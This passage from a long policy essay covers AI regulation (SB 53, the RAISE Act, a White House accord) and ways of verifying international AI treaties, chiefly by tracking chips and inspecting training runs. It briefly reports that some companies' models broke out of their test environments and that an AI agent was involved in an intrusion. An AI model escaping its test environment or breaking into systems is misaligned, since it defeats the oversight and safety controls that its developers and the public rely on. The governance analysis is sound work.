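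Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and a year later he signed Wiener's narrower SB 53. The law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state can fine them for breaking their own frameworks, which turns voluntary promises into legal duties. A company can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This should make silent revisions harder, though it gives outsiders no warning before a change takes effect.

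New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. The act takes effect in January 2027.

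| | Who checks | What they check | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | The European Commission's AI Office | Training-data summaries for all general-purpose models, documentation for most of them, and risk management for the largest | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn |
| **SB 1047 (vetoed)** | Outside auditors and California's attorney general | Safety plans, shutdown controls and whether the risk is unreasonable | A fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for later violations |
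| **SB 53, California** | The attorney general, while the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Whether a large developer publishes its framework, follows it and reports incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| **RAISE Act, New York** | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | Much the same, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
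| **White House accord** | The company's own staff, an outside auditor and a committee of the board | Whether the company's controls on its models work | No legal penalty |

A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could owe the EU $600 million but California only $1 million, which it earns in about 26 minutes. The smaller fine may still matter to a company that fears bad publicity or wants government contracts, but it would be less than the cost of delaying a major model by a week.

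SB 53 does not require outside audits, although an earlier draft did. Illinois's SB 315 requires them annually. This would let outsiders regularly check what developers report about themselves, though how well it works depends largely on who chooses and pays the auditor.

Two other California bills concern those who check AI systems. SB 813, as state senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, combines Scherer's incentive with Clark and Hadfield's private regulators. The attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have a defence against some claims for injury or damage. Developers would lose this defence if they lost their certificate, and a body could lose its designation for doing its job badly. Critics thought the defence would protect the industry from liability, and it could leave patients like those in the hospital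 example worse off than under Scherer's scheme, which still let them sue for negligence. AB 1405 deals with auditors' conduct rather than the safety of the models. It provides for AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and for people to report auditors' misconduct.

The national government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator assesses it independently, and a committee of independent board members makes sure that problems get fixed.

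The two-page accord covers outside auditing, which SB 53 does not require, but it creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Some signatories' models had recently broken out of their test environments, so those companies had reason to want better controls and also to avoid a law.

### Would an agency work?

Many critics fear that large companies would end up controlling their regulator. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, warned that FDA-style oversight could enable "check-box certification", distract from the powers agencies already have and give companies openings to capture the regulator. Tutt admitted the risk but thought that splitting oversight between many agencies would probably lead to incoherence and inaction. Anderljung and colleagues suggested involving a wide range of interest groups,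 rotating officials between jobs and making them wait before they can work for a company they regulated.

Regulatory capture can happen without corruption. A licence that costs $10 million in tests and legal fees would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion a year, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. Established companies could welcome such a rule for that reason alone. The usual remedy is to exempt small developers, as California does. This works while only rich companies can train dangerous models, but it will work less well if training becomes much cheaper, which was part of Newsom's objection to SB 1047.

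Regulation can also delay useful products. If an AI system would save 1,000 lives a year, a six-month wait for approval would mean about 500 deaths that it could have prevented, and nobody would ever know which deaths those were. Anderljung and colleagues added that badly designed rules could burden safety research. Tutt argued that some regulation is inevitable, so the real alternative to a capable agency is a slow and piecemeal response by courts and states. That is a good argument for having an agency, but it doesn't show that the agency should approve products in advance. The case for advance approval is strongest where one failure could be irreversible, because fines and lawsuits would come too late.

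Regulators' lack of expertise is a more practical problem. Britain's AI Security Institute has managed to hire skilled testers, but a licensing agency with equally good staff would still have to decide what evidence of safety to require. The FDA can ask whether patients in a trial recovered. Nobody has an equally clear test for whether a frontier model is safe, so a licensing agency today would have to rely on judgement, and would approve some unsafe models and reject some safe ones. Disclosure laws don't require regulators to make this decision, which probably helps explain why legislators have found them easiest to pass.

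Tutt also predicted that leaving regulation to the states would produce a "checkerboard" of different standards. New York's amendments made its rules more like California's, so the problem is smaller than he feared, but companies still face different deadlines and officials. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

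### The companies and the bills

OpenAI's support for regulation weakened when legislators wrote bills. In August 2024 it opposed SB 1047, arguing that the bill would slow innovation and drive people out of California, and that rules on national security belonged with the federal government. This was consistent with Altman's earlier testimony, in which he had asked Congress for a federal agency. When he next appeared before the Senate, in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful a heavy-handed system of prior approval would be, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". That answer is harder to reconcile with his earlier testimony, because a licence that a company needs before it can release a model is a form of prior approval.

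OpenAI seems to have favoured regulation in general more consistently than any particular rule. In 2022 it lobbied European officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk, according to documents that *Time* published a month after Altman's 2023 testimony. Altman may later have objected only to a heavy-handed version of regulation, or Chinese competition may have changed the situation.

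Anthropic first asked for large changes to SB 1047, including limits on the state's power to punish developers before any harm had occurred. Legislators accepted many of the changes, and Dario Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. It had less to lose from that law than most companies because it already published a safety framework, but the law also made it harder for Anthropic to ignore that framework.

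Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic later signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the duties on general-purpose models. Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the law. Musk supported SB 1047 even though it would have applied to xAI, which fits what he told the governors in 2017. xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security.

In the White House accord, these companies agreed that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. They set no date and specified no penalties.

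## Verifying international agreements on AI

A country that regulates its own AI companies has no power over those in other countries. If its rules slow its companies down, it will want evidence that its rivals are slowing down too, and getting that evidence requires an agreement that lets each side check on the other. In 2010, John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argued that such checks were impossible.

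### Research in a garage

McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, was replying to Joy, who wanted scientists to give up dangerous research and inspectors to verify that they had. His argument against a treaty runs like this:

1. The same AI research has military and commercial uses, so governments and companies both have strong reasons to continue it.

2. The research is easy to hide. A nuclear bomb takes a few known technologies, heavy infrastructure and more money than most groups other than states have. Many routes lead to "strong AI", a machine with general human abilities, and people can follow them in a garage or on a college's budget.

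3. International institutions could not even verify a ban on nuclear weapons, as Iran and North Korea had shown.

Conclusion: verifying a treaty to give up AI, or just AI weapons, is "a nonstarter".

He was equally doubtful about the oath that Joy wanted scientists to take. He argued that many would reject Joy's forecasts, that governments would not let their own scientists keep such an oath, and that even a sincere scientist could not predict which discoveries would lead to dangerous machines.

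*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that a ban on all military uses of AI is likely infeasible because the technology is so widely available.

The claim that AI development is easy to hide has become much weaker, because training a frontier model now takes so many chips that it leaves "a large physical and logistical footprint" (Shavit, 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*). By Shavit's figures, a run of 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations would occupy 412,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a year. At about 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw about 290 megawatts, roughly as much as 240,000 American homes.

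Smaller runs are still fairly easy to hide. A run of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, would keep about 315 of these chips busy for a year, and they would fit in 40 ordinary servers. Finishing in a month would take about 3,800 chips. Developers can therefore be detected by the size of their clusters if they are training near the frontier or racing to finish, but not if they have a modest budget and are willing to wait.

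McGinnis was not exactly wrong, because he had limited part of his claim to "current levels of technology". People can also still do research in a garage. Later proposals mostly accept this and try to limit only large training runs.

### What nuclear inspectors missed

McGinnis treated nuclear inspection as a failure. Baker examined the record in detail in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) and was more hopeful. OpenAI supported this work.

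Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors visit the declared sites, count and sample the material, and install cameras. In about 50 years, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under these safeguards.

Inspectors failed to notice secret nuclear facilities that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built while under standard nuclear safeguards agreements. Iraq had nearly made a weapon by the early 1990s. The agreements had this gap partly because negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find and report any secret plants.

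After Iraq, the IAEA wrote a stronger type of agreement, the Additional Protocol. States that accept one must declare more kinds of sites and admit inspectors to a wide range of places at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors still depend on tips from intelligence agencies to know where to look. Baker found no major failures under these agreements and identified Iran as the only state known to have pursued a weapon while under one. Inspectors detected man-made uranium at three undeclared Iranian sites.

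That record is good but short. A system that caught three out of three violations could still have a true detection rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. The record also leaves out any violations that remain secret.

The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow show how rivals came to accept inspection. The Soviet Union feared espionage and refused to admit inspectors under the first treaty, in 1972, so each side relied on satellites. From 1987 the two sides told each other where their missiles were and let inspectors count them. Hosts escorted the inspectors, examined their equipment and covered the parts of the missiles they wanted to keep secret. Inspections began with medium-range missiles and later extended to the more important long-range ones.

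Baker drew two main lessons for AI. Researchers should develop affordable ways to inspect AI chips without exposing secrets. States should also start with a limited inspection system, but give it enough authority that they can close its gaps quickly once they want to. Nuclear inspectors got stronger powers only after Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons, and states might not get a similar warning with AI.

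### An atomic agency for superintelligence

On 22 May 2023, six days after Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, he and his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*. They predicted that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than AGI.

The agency would have authority over any project above some threshold of capability or resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether a project met safety standards, limit how widely a developer deployed its system, and set security requirements. Altman and his colleagues hoped that tracking computing power and energy would make this oversight practical. Companies could first adopt some of the rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then enforce them. Projects below the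 threshold would need no licence or audit, and each country would decide questions such as what an AI may say.

The three founders also suggested limiting how much the most advanced systems could improve each year, or merging the leading projects into one run by major governments. Altman and Brockman returned to the idea of a limit in November 2026. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that they proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

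The 2023 post is clearer than Altman's 2015 list about what inspectors would do, but it still doesn't say where the threshold is. It also says that stopping superintelligence altogether would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

The proposal is more ambitious than the comparison with the IAEA suggests. The IAEA cannot close a plant. It reports serious problems to the United Nations, and states decide what to do. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in the United States and 15% in China. Both countries can veto action in the Security Council, so an agency with the IAEA's powers would be weakest against the two states with the most computing capacity. The IAEA also spends most of its effort on states without nuclear weapons. The missile treaties are a closer precedent because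 the two leading powers inspected each other. If one side cheated, the other's remedy was to withdraw, as the United States did from one treaty after accusing Russia of developing a banned missile.

### Catching a forbidden training run

Yonadav Shavit, a researcher at Harvard, had published a plan for tracking computing power that March. It assumes a developer who will break the rules only if it can still appear to follow them. The plan works as follows:

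1. Software built into each AI chip freezes it for an instant at random times, about once every ten days, and copies the piece of the model in its memory. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint that would not match if anyone altered the copy. The owner stores the copy, and the chip keeps the hash where the owner cannot change it.

2. The developer keeps a record of every large training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

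3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of all the chips the developer owns. They check each serial number, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering, either at the data centre or at a neutral site.

4. For each hash, the developer produces the record of the run it came from. The two sides check that this run would really have produced the copied weights, using methods that keep the data and the model secret.

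5. The inspectors use the verified record to see whether the run broke a rule, for example by using too many operations or training on code for cyber-attacks.

The plan relies on the fourth step. A piece of a model contains millions or billions of numbers, and the training data and settings determine them almost exactly. Shavit thought it would probably be very hard to invent an innocent run that produced the same numbers. But checking by repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, and even an honest repetition would not match perfectly because of small differences between chips. He presented this as a problem for researchers to solve. A developer that refused to produce a record would look guilty, as in a financial audit.

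Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. By the same arithmetic as for clean test runs, if 1% of the chips took part in a forbidden run, 300 random inspections have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one of them. This is true whether the developer owns 30,000 chips or three million, but it depends on several assumptions:

- The register is complete, and the developer cannot influence which chips the inspectors pick.

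- Each chip that took part has a snapshot. With one every ten days on average, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%, which reduces the overall chance of detection to about 94%.

- The snapshot is incriminating. A run looks legal until it passes the limit, so Shavit promises to catch only runs at least twice that size.

- Tampering with a chip leaves visible damage, and nobody can forge a training record.

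Shavit calculated how many inspections it would take to have a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days. These are his figures for a world with ten million AI chips as fast as an H100:

| Operations in the run | Chips needed to finish it in a year | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 10 | 2,430,000 |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ (Google's PaLM) | 82 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 77,200 |
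| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 412,000 | 58 |

The largest training runs are the easiest to catch because they use the largest share of the world's chips. Shavit also considered chips three times as fast, which would let a run of 10²⁵ operations use fewer of them. Catching that run would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If an inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day, this would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

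That is surprisingly few, but the number rises with the world's supply of chips. With 50 million chips, the same threshold would require 1,160 inspectors. AI chips can also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no reliable way to distinguish it from training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and even with more inspectors, the plan could not rule out a forbidden run on those.

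### Six layers of evidence

Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021) examines ways to verify AI arms control. By 2025 there were enough ideas that the difficulty was combining them. That July, Baker and colleagues, including Miles Brundage, arranged the main ones in six layers. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had thanked Brundage in their 2023 post, so at least one person worked on both the post and the 2025 paper.

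Inspectors would have to check whether the known data centres did only what their owners declared, and whether that work followed the rules. They would also have to find out whether anyone was hiding other data centres or a large, scattered collection of chips. Baker and colleagues designed each layer so that, once fully developed, it could do both jobs without the other layers.

| Layer | What it could reveal | How ready it was in 2025 |
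|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | What each chip has been running | Some versions were common, but states would need chip designs that they could all trust |
| **Taps on the cables between chips** | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Needed more research, and new hardware for the strongest versions |
| **Sensors such as power meters** | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Needed more research, sensors and separate trusted computers |
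| **Whistleblower programmes** | Violations that employees know about | Ready to set up |
| **Interviews with staff** | Contradictions between people's accounts | Simple, with precedents |
| **National intelligence** | Hidden sites, purchases and communications | Already available, but hard for other countries to check |

The three layers that rely on people were therefore the closest to ready. Baker and colleagues expected that a determined state could evade the other three until researchers made substantial progress.

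It is less clear how well the layers that are ready to use work. If 500 people know about a secret training run and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that someone does is 99%. If only 20 people know, it is 18%. Fewer people could need to know if AI systems do more of the research. The layers can also fail together, because engineers who are too afraid of their government to contact inspectors would probably also lie in interviews.

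AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic about simple methods. Under its proposal, inspectors would work alongside a company's staff, question them, examine the equipment and have AI agents search the company's files. An unapproved training run would then be as hard to hide as a plane taking off in front of an air-traffic controller. This is plausible for a known data centre, but a developer trying to evade the agreement would use one that inspectors didn't know about.

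### How a state could cheat

The most obvious way to cheat is to hide a data centre, as Iraq hid nuclear facilities. Shavit proposed to prevent this by tracking chips from the factory, which is possible because only a few companies make the most advanced ones. But hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already left the factory by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to find them all.

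A treaty that covered only the very largest runs could tolerate some missing chips. With 5,000 unregistered H100s, a state could secretly complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about three weeks and one of 1.3 × 10²⁶ in about ten months, but a run of 1.3 × 10²⁸ would take more than 80 years.

Algorithmic progress makes this worse every year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the requirement halved each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in five years. To keep catching such models, inspectors would have to carry out 32 times as many inspections, about 190,000 a year instead of 6,000. The member states would also have to agree to lower the limit repeatedly. Shavit thought that runs near the frontier would remain easy to detect, and he is probably right. But a dangerous model would still be dangerous after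 better ones exist, and eventually someone could train it on equipment that fits in a garage.

Inference, which means running a model after training, is harder still to control. Anyone who gets hold of a model's weights can copy them undetectably and, according to Shavit, run the model on consumer graphics cards, so inspectors who discover a forbidden training run 30 days after it finished may be too late. An analysis in War on the Rocks includes timely detection among its tests for any verification scheme. Shavit proposed setting the threshold for an alert well below the real limit and sampling chips continuously, so that inspectors could catch a training run before it finished. He rejected policing inference on people's own computers because it would require surveillance that he considered unethical.

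Large-scale inference, like training, needs data centres. A country could obey a limit on training and still run a million copies of a permitted model, perhaps to do AI research or attack networks. The six layers cover this use as well as training, and Shavit thought chips could take snapshots of a running model in much the same way.

Espionage may be the strongest reason to refuse inspectors. A model is much easier to steal than a missile, since a trillion weights can fit on a drive the size of a phone. In Shavit's plan, inspectors therefore see hashes rather than weights, and an owner can remove a server's storage before sending the chips away for inspection. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides vet any device attached to the chips and jointly guard the computers that analyse the results.

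The nuclear record on protecting confidential information is fairly encouraging. The IAEA has handled a great deal of it since 1970 and reported no substantiated case of its inspectors leaking any. States also feared that inspection would reveal military targets, yet Washington and Moscow eventually disclosed the locations of their missile bases. But a leading AI model is worth more to a thief than most of what nuclear inspectors see, so AI companies will probably want these protections to withstand serious attacks before relying on them.

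### Treaty, talks or standards?

Calls for an international slowdown multiplied in 2026. In June, Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argued for a complete ban on the grounds that nobody had a technical way to control such systems. In July, Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* reported on a plan by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040.

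The same month, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked Washington to back an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in the Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. Just over 1,100 people had signed the letter at launch, though the Free Beacon later wrote of thousands. The signatories wanted a means of slowing down rather than an immediate slowdown, so even someone who opposed a pause could have signed. Their request fits the six layers well, since the missing devices need this sort of research.

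Dario Amodei joined calls for global cooperation in September, shortly before President Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping of China. The two governments had already agreed in November 2024 that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons. According to the Korea Times, American and Chinese economic officials had also been discussing the misuse of AI and its risks to financial stability. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda.

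On 25 September, after the summit, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. In a statement the next day, Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry, a quick call over the incident channel might persuade Beijing that this was not an attack by the United States. But the American official would first have to know what had happened, and OpenAI took a week to find that out after the Hugging Face attack. The Chinese official would also have to take the American's word for it, because the channel gives neither side a right to inspect anything.

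*Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes two bodies that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. A scientific panel is meant to assess the evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance is meant to help countries agree, but neither is responsible for verification.

Sceptics of a treaty often cite the record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Free Beacon article points out that four countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the original five, and argues that American protection did more than the treaty to stop others. The point about protection is reasonable, but the count is weaker evidence because India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it several years before acquiring its weapons. Baker found that no state had acquired nuclear weapons while a member. This record suggests that the difficulty is getting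 the right countries to join and stay. An AI treaty needs fewer members to be useful, but it would be close to worthless without the United States or China.

Verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint, as the War on the Rocks analysis states explicitly. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if the two sides agreed on warning signs and on brakes they could enforce. That seems right, since Washington and Moscow hardly trusted each other when they signed the INF Treaty in 1987. But both sides would still have to prefer mutual restraint to a race.

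In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) thinks that Beijing will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to get an agreement. This might work, but the threat could also convince Beijing that the agreement was a trap.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that the United States may not need a deal with China to slow its own AI development. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies delayed their releases by six months, Chinese developers would therefore lose much of what they learn from, and the gap might barely change. This is a good argument for a modest slowdown by one country, but not for a delay until 2040,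 because Chinese developers would slow down but not stop.

By December the prospects for a treaty still looked poor. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay that the Greek site Zougla republished, Robert Trager (2026) described the two governments' efforts to cooperate on safety as weak and overshadowed by distrust. Trager, who studies international governance at Oxford, saw little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI. He proposed a new international body, modelled on those in global finance, to set standards for AI.

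The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, is an example of such a body. Its rules have no legal force until each country writes them into its own law. Governments find this much easier to accept than foreign inspectors, but it also lets them delay. The committee finished its last major set of rules in 2017, and the United States had not adopted them by the agreed date of January 2023.

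Before any government is willing to accept limits on AI, a standards body could agree on how to count training compute, what chips should record and how to report accidents. Negotiators would then have much less to settle if an accident suddenly created demand for a treaty, as the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme created demand for stronger inspections.
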